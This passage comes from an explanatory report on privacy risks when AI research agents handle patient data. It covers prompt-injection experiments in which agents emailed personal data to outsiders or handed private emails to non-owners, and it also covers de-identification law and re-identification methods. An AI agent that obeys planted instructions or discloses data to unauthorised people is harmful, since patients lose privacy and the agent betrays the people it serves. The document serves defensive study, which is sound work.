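Without a check, DeepSeek silently opened identifiers in 3.7% of trials that didn't need them. Any of the three checks reduced this to almost zero. Even DeepSeek's review of its own decisions did so, which suggests that the model could often identify unnecessary access when made to check.

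These figures are a best case. Lee, Banerjee and Lee gave the two reviewing models the same criterion they had used to label the tasks, and the fixed rule simply applied those labels, so its perfect score was guaranteed. A hospital would have to write its own criterion, and many research tasks would be harder to classify than "confirm this patient's phone number". The researchers also used only two of the seven framings to test whether needed accesses were blocked.

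The three checks have not been tested against injected instructions, and some might hold up better than others. The two reviewing models read the user's request and the first model's reasoning before deciding, so planted text that has already influenced that reasoning might influence their decisions too. The third check, a fixed rule, doesn't process text, so planted text can't influence it, but it works only if the hospital knows in advance what type of task the agent is doing.

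That condition is often easy to meet in research. A study of survival after cancer treatment almost never needs names, so the group can leave out the identifier tool. Lee, Banerjee and Lee recommend matching tools to the type of task where possible. It is harder to withhold data the study needs. The cancer group's agent has to read age, diagnosis and treatment to do its job, and a check on necessity would rightly allow that.

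### Ways out

Once an agent has read patient data, the data can leave in several ways, all of which have ordinary uses in research.

| Way out | Ordinary use | Who could receive the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web requests | Searching for papers, opening pages, looking up a genetic variant | The search company, or whoever runs the site |
| Messages | Emailing a colleague, posting in a team's chat | Anyone the agent can write to |
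| Shared files | Saving results to a folder or a code repository | Everyone who can open it, now or later |
| Calls to outside models | Asking another company's model to summarise notes | The company that runs the model |
| The finished report | Tables, figures and descriptions of cases | Co-authors, reviewers and eventually readers |

Web requests send information out as well as bring it in, which is easy to overlook. *ToolMinimize* (Li, 2026) found that agents routinely put more private information into tool calls than the tools need, even with no attacker involved. Some of this information doesn't look private. For example, a query that links a person to Memorial Sloan Kettering implies a diagnosis, because the hospital treats cancer. Across 307 calls, software that rewrote each call before it was sent reduced the exposure of private information by 81% to 92%, by Li's own measure, and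 the tools still received everything they needed.

The agent's own model may run on another company's computers, in which case patient data leave the hospital as soon as the agent reads them. This isn't exfiltration if the hospital has authorised the company to handle the data under a suitable contract, but the same upload to a company without one may be a reportable breach. The file and the model may be identical in both cases, so an agent can't tell them apart unless someone has told it which services the hospital has approved. If a different company runs a second model to check the first one's decisions, that company also receives the data, as Lee, Banerjee and Lee point out.

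The report is the only channel that a research group can't block, since the agent is there to produce it. Even if an egress control (a rule outside the model that limits where an agent can send data) stopped the agent from contacting an unknown website, the agent could still describe a 41-year-old patient with a very rare tumour in a paragraph that the group then publishes.

### Experiments in which agents gave data away

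Most of the medical experiments on planted text ended with a changed answer. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, measured whether an injected instruction could make an agent send out personal data it had seen while doing a legitimate job. They simulated a banking assistant with 11 tools and 16 ordinary tasks, such as making a payment or summarising transactions. In the material the assistant read, they planted an instruction to email some of the customer's details to an outsider. All the customers and accounts were fictitious.

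Across six models, the attacks succeeded about 20% of the time on average, and about 40% of the time against the weakest, Llama 4. Alizadeh and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any sensitive detail leaked, and the success rate depended heavily on which details the injected text requested. When it requested only a password, five of the six models never complied. When it requested details such as the account balance and address, but not the password, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 93% of the time and Llama 4 55%. There were 16 tasks for each type of request, so 93% probably means 15 successes out of 16.

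When the injected text asked for a password and another detail, models often sent the other detail and explained that they couldn't share the password. They seem to have learned that certain kinds of data are dangerous to share, rather than that a stranger shouldn't receive any of a customer's data. If current models share this weakness, they may protect a patient's name or social security number much better than quasi-identifiers such as an admission date or a postcode, though we can't infer the size of that gap from a banking test.

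Alizadeh and colleagues then wrote 32 more tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. The attacks succeeded about 15% of the time on average, more often in tasks that involved looking up personal information or authorising access, and less often in tasks such as transferring money. They suggest that planted requests work better when they resemble what the user asked for. Research agents spend much of their time retrieving data, so planted requests for data may work relatively well on them.

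On the original 16 tasks, two defences reduced the attack success rate to zero: a separate classifier that looked for injected text, and repeating the user's instructions after every tool call. On the full set, no defence reduced it to zero, and repeating the instructions was much less effective.

All six models are now old, and the newer ones that Chen and colleagues tested varied widely in how well they protected privacy. The 20% average is therefore not a reliable estimate for a current agent, but the experiment shows the complete sequence, from planted text to personal data in a stranger's inbox.

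In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom and let people attack them directly. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had their own email accounts, long-term memory, a shared chat server and the ability to run commands. Many of the researchers who approached an agent were not its owner.

One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails in a particular format. Ash returned a file with the senders and subject lines of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher. When the researcher then asked for the contents, Ash supplied the text of nine emails from other people's conversations.

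In another test, Shapira and colleagues planted a fictional owner's social security number, bank account number and medical details in routine emails. The agent refused a direct request for the social security number, but when the same person asked for the full emails, it handed them over unredacted. This resembles the banking result. In both experiments, the agent withheld a sensitive item when someone named it but released the same or similar information as part of an ordinary-looking request.

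In both disclosures, a person asked for the information and the agent failed to check whether that person was entitled to it. Neither involved an injected instruction. Both agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model. Two other agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and also carried out many requests from people who weren't their owner. One of them became suspicious of a request to arrange a meeting with its owner and refused, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process. Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures rather than count how often they happen, so their cases show only that such disclosures are possible.

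A research group's agent needs to account for who is asking as well as what its documents contain. A hospital might approve five people to see a table, then connect an agent that can read it to a chat channel that fifty people can use. Unless the agent or its tools check each person's permission, all fifty may have access to the table.

### Flaws in working products

Researchers have also found these weaknesses in software that people use. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An attacker could have emailed an employee planted text that made Copilot leak sensitive data without the employee doing anything. The researchers who found the flaw reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in 2025 and says no customers were affected. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) cites EchoLeak as a real-world incident, but "flaw" is more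 accurate because no theft is known to have followed.

Other vendors have been slower. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) reports flaws in software that lets an agent manage someone's email. Of the 67 vendors notified, 22 acknowledged the problem. The reports led to 16 entries in the public catalogue of security flaws, but the flaws had not been fixed when the paper appeared. Hospitals that let staff choose their own email assistants could easily be using one of these products without knowing it.

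As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of patient records lost through an injected instruction, but experiments and product flaws have demonstrated the parts of such a loss separately. Planted text has changed what models do with medical records, injected instructions have made a simulated banking agent email personal data to an outsider, and EchoLeak showed that a widely used product could leak data in the same way. The claim that these parts would work together in a research agent holding real patient data is an inference, but a strong one, because an ordinary research agent like the cancer group's already meets all three conditions for a leak.

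The likelihood of such a loss is much less certain. Planted text has no effect unless the agent finds and reads it, and *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* criticises earlier tests for giving the text directly to the model instead of checking whether an ordinary search would find it. The lack of public cases is fairly weak evidence that these attacks are still rare in medicine, because a hospital that discovered a leak might never trace it to a sentence in a document.

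### Losses that needed no attacker

Hospitals have already lost patient data to AI tools through ordinary mistakes. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI* (Diaz, 2026) reports that Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore began notifying 3,182 patients in October 2026 that an employee had uploaded their data to an AI tool the hospital hadn't approved. A local news article, *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), says the data were in a spreadsheet of admissions and treatment between May and September. The spreadsheet may have included names, medical record numbers, treatment dates and medications, but no social security numbers. The hospital found the upload during an internal review, told the employee to delete the file and the conversation, and asked the tool's operator to delete the data too.

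The employee's purpose is not public, but a similar mistake happened in research. Loma Linda University Health (2026), a medical centre in California, disclosed that someone had inadvertently uploaded a file of patient information to an outside AI platform on May 25, 2026, during an IRB-approved study. The file may have included medical record numbers, dates of birth and some clinical information about orthopaedic care. An IRB decides whether a study may use the data, but its approval doesn't prevent a team member from putting the file in the wrong place.

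In both cases a person chose to upload a file. A case in Ontario came closer to an agent leaking data by itself. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, describes how Otter.ai, a tool that transcribes meetings, joined and recorded an online meeting about liver patients in September 2024. The hospital had never removed a physician who left in June 2023 from the meeting invitation, which had gone to the physician's personal email address against hospital policy. More than a year after leaving, the physician installed Otter.ai on a personal device, and the tool found the invitation in the calendar and joined the meeting.

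Doctors at the meeting discussed seven patients, and the transcript included the patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. Otter.ai then emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to the 65 people on the invitation. Of these, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital.

Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* describes Otter.ai as a physician's AI agent, which attended a meeting without the physician. The tool met two of the three conditions for an attack because it could access private data and send it out. It normally recorded meetings and emailed summaries, so the breach required no injected instructions, and a model that resisted all such instructions would not have prevented it.

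The hospital cancelled the invitation and blocked Otter.ai and similar tools on its own network. The block would probably not have prevented this breach, since the physician no longer worked there and the tool joined from outside. The hospital had also told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but never received confirmation. The commissioner's office recommended that the hospital send its own deletion request, check that departing staff lose access to calendar invitations, and require hosts of meetings about patients to admit each participant manually.

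## What de-identification standards require

Hospitals can reduce the harm from a loss like the one at Johns Hopkins Bayview by de-identifying data before a person or an agent works with them. In the United States, HIPAA allows two methods. Safe Harbor is a checklist, while Expert Determination requires a specialist to assess the risk. Data that pass either one are no longer PHI, and HHS says in its de-identification guidance that HIPAA's Privacy Rule no longer limits who may use or receive them. HHS also acknowledges that a very small risk of identification remains.

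### Safe Harbor

Under Safe Harbor, a hospital removes 18 categories of identifier that belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members.

| Kind of detail | Safe Harbor categories |
| --- | --- |
| Names and contact details | Names; telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses |
| Place and time | Places smaller than a state; dates more specific than a year |
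| Numbers issued to a person | Social security numbers; medical record numbers; health plan numbers; account numbers; certificate and licence numbers |
| Vehicles, devices and the internet | Vehicle identifiers; device identifiers; web addresses; IP addresses |
| The body | Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints; full-face photographs |
| Anything else | Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code |

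Parts of an identifier count too, so a table with patients' initials or the last four digits of their Social Security numbers would fail.

The date rule covers every date directly related to a patient, including birth, admission, discharge, death and laboratory tests. The hospital may keep only the year. It may also keep ages up to 89, but must put everyone older into a single category of 90 or over. If a patient was born in 1910 and treated in 2010, the hospital must list the year of birth in the table as "on or before 1920", because the two years together would reveal an age of about 100.

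The hospital may keep the first three digits of a US ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. Otherwise, it must change them to 000. In the 2000 census, 17 of these areas had 20,000 people or fewer.

The cancer group's table of 1,200 patients would need few changes to meet Safe Harbor. It already leaves out names and gives the year of treatment instead of the date, so the hospital would mainly have to group the oldest patients and look for unusual details. A study that depends on exact admission dates can't use Safe Harbor, but it may be able to use Expert Determination.

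Removing the 18 categories isn't enough if the hospital has "actual knowledge" that someone could identify a patient from what remains, alone or combined with other information. HHS defines this as clear and direct knowledge. In one of its examples, a record lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. In another, a patient gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once, and the hospital knows the media reported it. A hospital also has actual knowledge if someone tells it that the recipient has a table or algorithm that can identify the patients.

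Knowing that researchers have re-identified similar data does not by itself give a hospital the "actual knowledge" that would rule out Safe Harbor. HHS intended Safe Harbor to be a simple method and does not expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has a researcher's skills. A hospital could therefore know that language models can match records to news stories and still meet the actual-knowledge condition.

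The hospital could also meet the condition if it had never seen the local newspaper's article about the man with a very rare tumour, even though an agent might find that article with one search. If the hospital's own agent then matched the man to his row, the row would probably become PHI again, because HHS explains that de-identified data regain HIPAA's protection when the hospital holding them identifies the person they describe.

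### Expert Determination

In an Expert Determination, someone with appropriate statistical knowledge and experience must find that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is "very small", taking into account other information reasonably available to that recipient. The expert must document the methods and results. HHS does not require the expert to have a particular degree. It sets no numerical limit on the risk, because the risk from the same data can differ between environments.

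HHS describes three properties that experts look for in each detail:

- whether it stays the same, as a birth date does and a blood glucose level doesn't;
- whether an outside source lists it next to people's names, as birth and marriage registers do;
- how few people share it.

Whether a record singles out one person depends largely on the combination of details in it. HHS cites estimates that year of birth, sex and the first three digits of a ZIP code single out about 0.04% of US residents, while full date of birth, sex and a five-digit ZIP code single out more than half.

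A distinctive record can be tied to a patient only by someone who can match it to a source that includes names. A set of laboratory results may be unique to one patient, but few people outside health care have access to a source that links those results to a name. Experts also consider the price of these sources. HHS notes that voter registers were free in North Carolina and cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so an expert might judge the same table riskier in North Carolina.

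When the risk is too high, the expert can suppress details by deleting a column, a row or a single value. Generalisation makes details less precise, for example by replacing an age of 36 with "35 to 44". Perturbation replaces details with similar but false values, such as a random age within two years of the true one. All three methods make the data less useful for research. The hospital can also ask recipients to sign an agreement not to identify anyone. Some experts put an expiry date on their determinations because technology and the available outside data change, though HIPAA doesn't require one.

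### Measuring risk by group size

One measure experts use is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every row has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 other rows, so each patient is hidden in a group of at least k. In this invented table, the quasi-identifiers are age, sex and year of treatment.

| Patient | Age | Sex | Year treated | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60–69 | Female | 2023 | Lung cancer |
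| 2 | 60–69 | Female | 2023 | Bowel cancer |
| 3 | 60–69 | Female | 2023 | Lymphoma |
| 4 | 60–69 | Female | 2023 | Lung cancer |
| 5 | 70–79 | Male | 2023 | Pancreatic cancer |
| 6 | 70–79 | Male | 2023 | Pancreatic cancer |
| 7 | 70–79 | Male | 2023 | Pancreatic cancer |
| 8 | 40–49 | Male | 2024 | Sarcoma |

Patients 1 to 4 form a group of four. Someone who knows that one of them is in the table, and knows her age, sex and year of treatment, can only guess which of the four rows is hers. The chance of guessing correctly is 1 divided by the size of the group, which is 1/4 here. For patients 5 to 7 it is 1/3, and for patient 8, who is alone, it is 1. Because k is the size of the smallest group, this table is only 1-anonymous. If the hospital deleted patient 8's row, the table would be 3-anonymous.

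The true risk may be lower than 1/k if the person searching doesn't know who is in the table. For example, five men in the region might match patient 8, and four of them might never have gone to this hospital. HHS says that when experts can't find out how many matching people are missing from the table, they cautiously assume there are none.

HHS doesn't set a value of k, the minimum group size, for all health data, but some other bodies use a specific number. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) cites a risk threshold of 0.09 that Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner used in 2016. That threshold requires groups of at least 11, because the risk is 1/11, or about 0.09, in a group of 11 and 1/10, or 0.10, in a group of 10. The US agency that runs Medicare also uses a minimum of 11. Its small-cell rule bars researchers from publishing a count of 10 or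 fewer patients.

Even a large group doesn't protect a patient's diagnosis if every member has the same one. Patients 5, 6 and 7 all have pancreatic cancer, so anyone who knows that a neighbour in his seventies is among the men treated in 2023 learns his diagnosis with certainty, despite having only a 1/3 chance of picking his row. The diagnosis would be just as certain if the group had 11 members who all had pancreatic cancer.

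l-diversity addresses this problem. In its simplest form, it requires every group to contain at least l different values of the sensitive detail, which here is the diagnosis. The group of women has three different diagnoses and meets the requirement for l = 3, while the group of men has only one. But counting different values isn't always enough. If 98 patients in a group of 100 have pancreatic cancer and the other two have different cancers, the group has three diagnoses, yet a guess of pancreatic cancer would be right 98% of the time.

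t-closeness instead compares each group with the whole table. It requires the distribution of diagnoses in every group to be within a distance t of the distribution overall, so that knowing someone's group reveals little more than the table as a whole does. For categories such as diagnoses, a common measure of distance is

½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the share of the group with diagnosis i and qᵢ is the share of the table. After the hospital deletes patient 8, pancreatic cancer accounts for 3/7 of the table and all of the group of men. Their group's distance from the table is 4/7, or about 0.57, and the women's is 3/7, or about 0.43. The table therefore satisfies t-closeness only if t is at least 0.57, which is a weak guarantee.

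A small t can make the data useless. If t were 0, every group would have the same share of each diagnosis, and the table could no longer show whether a cancer was more common in men or in older people. Researchers often want the data in order to study such differences.

### Anonymous data in the EU and UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. People are identifiable if the organisation that holds the data, or someone else, could identify them by means it is reasonably likely to use. That likelihood depends on cost, time and the available technology. The GDPR does not list identifiers whose removal would make hospital data anonymous.

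If a hospital replaces names with codes and keeps the key separately, the data are pseudonymised. They remain personal data for the hospital because it can use the key to identify each patient. HIPAA is more lenient. Under Safe Harbor, a table can count as de-identified even if the hospital keeps a key, provided it doesn't derive the codes from information about the patients or disclose how to reverse them.

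Pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient without the key. The EU's highest court considered this issue in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a failed bank's former shareholders and creditors and sent some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consulting firm Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them it would share their data, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle data, agreed. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision, but in September 2025 the highest court set aside that judgment and sent the case back.

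The Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. Depending on the circumstances, pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to tell people about the transfer of their comments, because that duty depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments. The case concerned the rules for EU institutions, but the law firm Baker Botts notes in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same way.

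By the same reasoning, if a hospital sent a table of coded records to an AI company, the data could be anonymous for the company but still personal data for the hospital. The hospital would probably still have to tell patients that the company might receive their data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, took account of the ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) and invited comments until 30 October 2026. The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) confirms that under the draft, anonymity depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with them. Digital Policy Alert (2026) reports that the likelihood of identification must be negligible. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026) says the draft recommends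 reassessing anonymised data periodically, because advances in AI may increase the risk of identification.

EU legislation has not changed the definition of personal data since the ruling, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a paragraph to the GDPR's definition as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reports that member states' negotiators had removed the paragraph from their draft by February 2026. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The proposal then went into negotiations among the EU institutions,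 so the final text could still differ.

Organisations can pay heavily for calling data anonymous when they aren't. Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million for this, according to Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*

The UK's data protection regulator recommends a more concrete check, the "motivated intruder" test. A hospital applying it judges whether a reasonably competent person who wanted to identify someone in the data could succeed using the internet, libraries and public documents. The intruder may make enquiries, but has no specialist skills such as hacking and doesn't commit crimes. Unlike Safe Harbor, this test requires the hospital to consider what somebody could find on the web.

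### How well tools remove identifiers from notes

HHS requires a hospital using Safe Harbor to find and remove any listed identifier that is recognisable as one, wherever it appears, including in clinical notes. If a note says only "Newark, NJ", the hospital may leave those words in if nobody can tell whether they refer to the patient's home, a previous clinic or the site of a car accident.

Hospitals have too many notes to check by hand, so they use software to remove identifiers. Researchers usually report the software's recall, the share of identifiers it removes, and its precision, the share of its removals that were identifiers. The software exposes patients when it misses identifiers, and it can delete medical information when it removes other text by mistake.

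*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error on 100 notes from the children's cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital. Trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in them. The language models' instructions listed HIPAA's 18 categories.

| Tool | Recall | Precision |
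| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed text patterns | 57% | 96% |
| Stanford TiDE, a purpose-built system | 76% | about 80% |
| OpenMed PII, a purpose-built system | 80% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | 70% |

At 96%, Sonnet still missed 211 identifiers, or about two per note. Of these, 61 were details recognizable mainly to people who know the hospital, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital or a building's name. When Palacios and colleagues named these kinds of detail in the instructions, the 61 misses fell to 13. But Sonnet then deleted more medical content by mistake, and adding examples of what to keep only partly restored its precision.

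The annotators had missed many of the same local details. Across the 100 notes, the language models removed 414 items that the annotators hadn't marked, and the scoring counted these as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of them and found that all were identifiers. Palacios and colleagues then relabelled the ten notes with the largest disagreements, adding 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. With the basic instructions, Sonnet's recall on those notes fell from 97% to 85% because it had left in some of the newly labelled identifiers. When the instructions named the local details, its recall was 98%.

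Palacios and colleagues chose the ten notes where the problem was probably worst, so their result doesn't show that published recall figures are generally 12 points too high. They also wrote the extra instructions after studying errors in the same 100 notes, so the gain might be smaller on new notes. TiDE normally uses a list of each patient's known details, which it didn't have in the main test. But on a second set of 49 notes from the same hospital, its recall was about 97% with or without such a list, so its weak result in the main test may have more to do with the cancer notes than with the missing list.

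Palacios and colleagues also defined identifiers more broadly than some hospitals would. HHS doesn't explicitly require hospitals to remove staff names, for example. The researchers included local details because childhood cancer is rare, so the name of a specialist hospital, an unusual diagnosis and a date could together identify a child.

Results also vary between collections of notes. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) tested several tools on 2,000 discharge summaries and 204 referral letters. ClinicalBERT, a smaller language model trained for this task, had a precision of 89% on the summaries and 20% on the letters. Part of the difference may come from the labels, because the researchers didn't count clinic and doctor details in the letters as identifiers. Llama 3.3 removed 99% of the identifying words from the letters and 94% from the summaries,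 but about a quarter of the words it removed in each set weren't identifiers. Words removed by mistake can include a drug or a diagnosis that a study needs.

Aghakasiri and colleagues also found that researchers report different measures, some of which can make a tool look better than it is. In one study they reviewed, GPT-4 had an accuracy of 99% but a recall of only 83%. Accuracy counts every word that the tool correctly leaves alone, and most words in a note aren't identifiers.

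### When the recipient is an agent with web search

Safe Harbor requires a hospital to remove the same identifiers whoever receives the data. The hospital doesn't have to consider whether the table will go to a statistician or to an agent that can search the web, unless it has actual knowledge of a way to identify someone. HHS's guidance doesn't discuss agents. A hospital that had seen its own agent identify patients in similar data would find it harder to deny actual knowledge than one that had only read about the possibility.

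Expert Determination depends on the recipient's abilities, so the expert should know which tools the agent has. If a hospital adds web search after the determination, the expert's conclusion may no longer hold, because the agent can find outside information that the expert assumed the recipient wouldn't look for. In the EU, the same change could turn a table from anonymous into personal data for the group that runs the agent. The agent's speed also matters, because the EU test depends partly on the cost and time needed to identify someone.

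An expert who assesses whether a table is de-identified considers the risk from an anticipated recipient, who may have promised not to identify anyone. If an injected instruction makes the agent send the table to a stranger, the assessment may not apply, because the stranger has made no such promise and may have outside data that the expert never considered.

Web search can also change which details count as quasi-identifiers. In the invented table, patient 3 is one of four women with the same age group and year of treatment. Suppose an agent finds an article about a named woman in her sixties whom the hospital treated for lymphoma in 2023. Diagnosis then becomes a quasi-identifier. Her group shrinks from four to one, and the probability of choosing her row rises from 1/4 to 1, even though the table hasn't changed.

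Huang and colleagues propose a way to test text for re-identification risk before releasing it. A simulated attacker ranks the people a document might describe, and the tester uses documents about known people to measure how often the ranking is right. For each new document, the method produces a list that contains the true person with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the list has only three names, the hospital can remove more details or withhold the document. The guarantee assumes that the new documents resemble the test documents and that the true person is among the candidates. It applies only to the specified attacker, including its databases and whether it can search the web. The tester must repeat the measurements after any change to the model or to the web data it uses.

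An agent can reveal enough to identify someone even if it never releases a table of patient data. *PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a hospital's agent that asked more capable outside models for advice about emergency patients. The study measured k-anonymity across everything the agent sent out by counting how many of the 205,504 patients in a registry matched the clinical facts in its messages. In one example, only nine patients matched the combined facts from several messages, which gives a re-identification risk of 1/9, or about 0.11.

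Wang and colleagues tested two local models. With one of them, an ordinary agent's messages narrowed the registry to ten or fewer patients in 74% of cases. Training the model to avoid identifying disclosures reduced this to 0%. The 74% is close to a worst case because the study assumed that the attacker could search the whole registry, which few outsiders could do. The researchers measured the messages together because each one might match thousands of patients while the full set matches only a few. A hospital that checks each of an agent's web searches separately could likewise miss that the searches together match only a few patients.

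## Re-identifying patient records after names are removed

Wang and colleagues showed that an agent's messages can narrow a registry to a handful of patients, but that alone does not name any of them. Identifying the person behind a de-identified record usually takes several steps. The record has to be unusual enough to stand out, someone has to match it to another source, that source has to include a name, and the name has to be right. Many published success rates cover only one or two of these steps, and some of the highest come from data unrelated to patients.

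### The classic studies

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave each voter's name, address, postcode, sex and date of birth. An insurance database of about 135,000 patients had been released without names but still included postcode, sex and date of birth. Sweeney matched these three details against the voter list to find the hospital record of William Weld, then the state's governor. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that this combination was probably unique for 87% of Americans.

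That figure is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle couldn't fully explain the difference but suspected the 1990 data, because the only census file searchable by postcode was a sample that grouped ages into five-year bands.

Golle's method also shows why the full date of birth matters so much. Census tables give people's ages but not their birthdays, so Golle assumed that births are spread evenly over the year. If n people of the same sex and year of birth live in one postcode, the chance that a given one of them shares a birthday with none of the others is

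(364/365)^(n − 1).

For Americans under 50, typically about 200 people shared the same sex, postcode and year of birth, so the chance that a person's full birth date was unique within that group was about 58%. With only the year of birth instead of the full date, 0.2% of the population was unique. Safe Harbor allows only the year and at most three digits of the postcode, so a compliant table no longer contains Sweeney's combination of sex, full postcode and full birth date. Golle also found that people become easier to single out after about 50, which matters for cancer data because many patients are older.

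Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that non-demographic details can also identify people. Netflix had released the film ratings of about half a million subscribers without names. Narayanan and Shmatikov's program compared a few ratings known to belong to one person with every record, giving more weight to rarely rated films (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, 2026). A handful of ratings was often enough to pick out the right record. Like film ratings, a list of prescriptions could identify a patient even though few people would expect it to.

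These demonstrations led some writers to conclude that de-identification doesn't work. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, checked that conclusion against 14 attacks that had actually identified people. On average, the attackers identified 26% of records. The average for health data was 34%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0% to 74% because there were so few studies. Only two of the attacks used data de-identified to an existing standard, and only one of these involved health data. That attack identified 0.013% of records, or about 1 in 7,700.

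El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to judge de-identification methods. They expected publication to bias the evidence in both directions, because researchers are less likely to attempt or publish an attack that identifies almost nobody, while a person who identifies patients for a bad purpose has good reason to keep quiet. In *Correction*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all of them did consulting work on de-identification. These interests don't make their count wrong, but a single attack on properly de-identified health data is weak support for any general claim.

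### Why a unique record may not lead to a name

Sweeney's later work shows that the number of people named can be well below the number with unique details. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that her team examined the profiles of 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, which publishes health and genetic information that participants agree to share. About 579 had given their postcode, sex and date of birth. The team named 241 of them, or 42%, using voter lists and other public records. If about 63% of the 579 were unique, as Golle's estimate suggests, then many people with a unique combination were not named, presumably because the team found no matching public record.

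The project confirmed that 97% of the names were correct, counting nicknames. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's lab, gives a range of 84% to 97%. These results come from real health profiles, but the volunteers had chosen to publish details that Safe Harbor would remove.

A match may also be wrong, because most de-identified tables cover only part of a population and someone outside the table may have the same details as someone in it. Some companies and statisticians have argued that this uncertainty protects everyone in an incomplete table. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) responded by calculating how likely a given match is to be correct.

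Let n be the number of people in the population and p the chance that a randomly chosen person has a particular set of details. Given that one person has those details, the probability that nobody else does is

(1 − p)^(n − 1),

and the probability that a match is correct is

[1 − (1 − p)^n] / (np).

Rocher and colleagues estimated a 58% probability that Weld's postcode, sex and date of birth were unique in Massachusetts, and a 77% probability that Sweeney's match was correct. The second probability is higher because even when several people share the same details, a random pick among them is sometimes right. If the database had also recorded that Weld had five children, the probability of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

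Estimating p is difficult without seeing the whole population. Rocher and colleagues trained a statistical model on the released sample to learn how common each detail is and how the details go together. With a 1% sample of US census data, only about 5% of the records the model rated more than 95% likely to be unique turned out not to be unique. A hospital that releases a small fraction of its patient records therefore can't assume that every match will be too uncertain to matter.

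Rocher and colleagues are best known for reporting in their abstract that 15 demographic details would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans. But the calculation in the paper shows that the 15 details would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. To identify those people by name, someone would also need a source that lists the details next to names, and few sources list all 15.

Lison and Anderson (2025) point out in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* that masking names doesn't stop someone who has the original document from matching it to the masked copy, since most of the wording is the same. They worked with court cases and Wikipedia biographies rather than patient notes. When a language model simply rewrote each masked text, it removed only 40% to 50% of the phrases that pointed to a single original. Such a link is of little use to a stranger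 who has only the masked copy, but it matters more inside a hospital, where an agent may be able to open both versions.

### What studies of patient records found

Clinical notes contain many details that no list of identifiers covers. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested how much those details reveal, using 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They removed the identifiers with the de-identification program Philter. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note.

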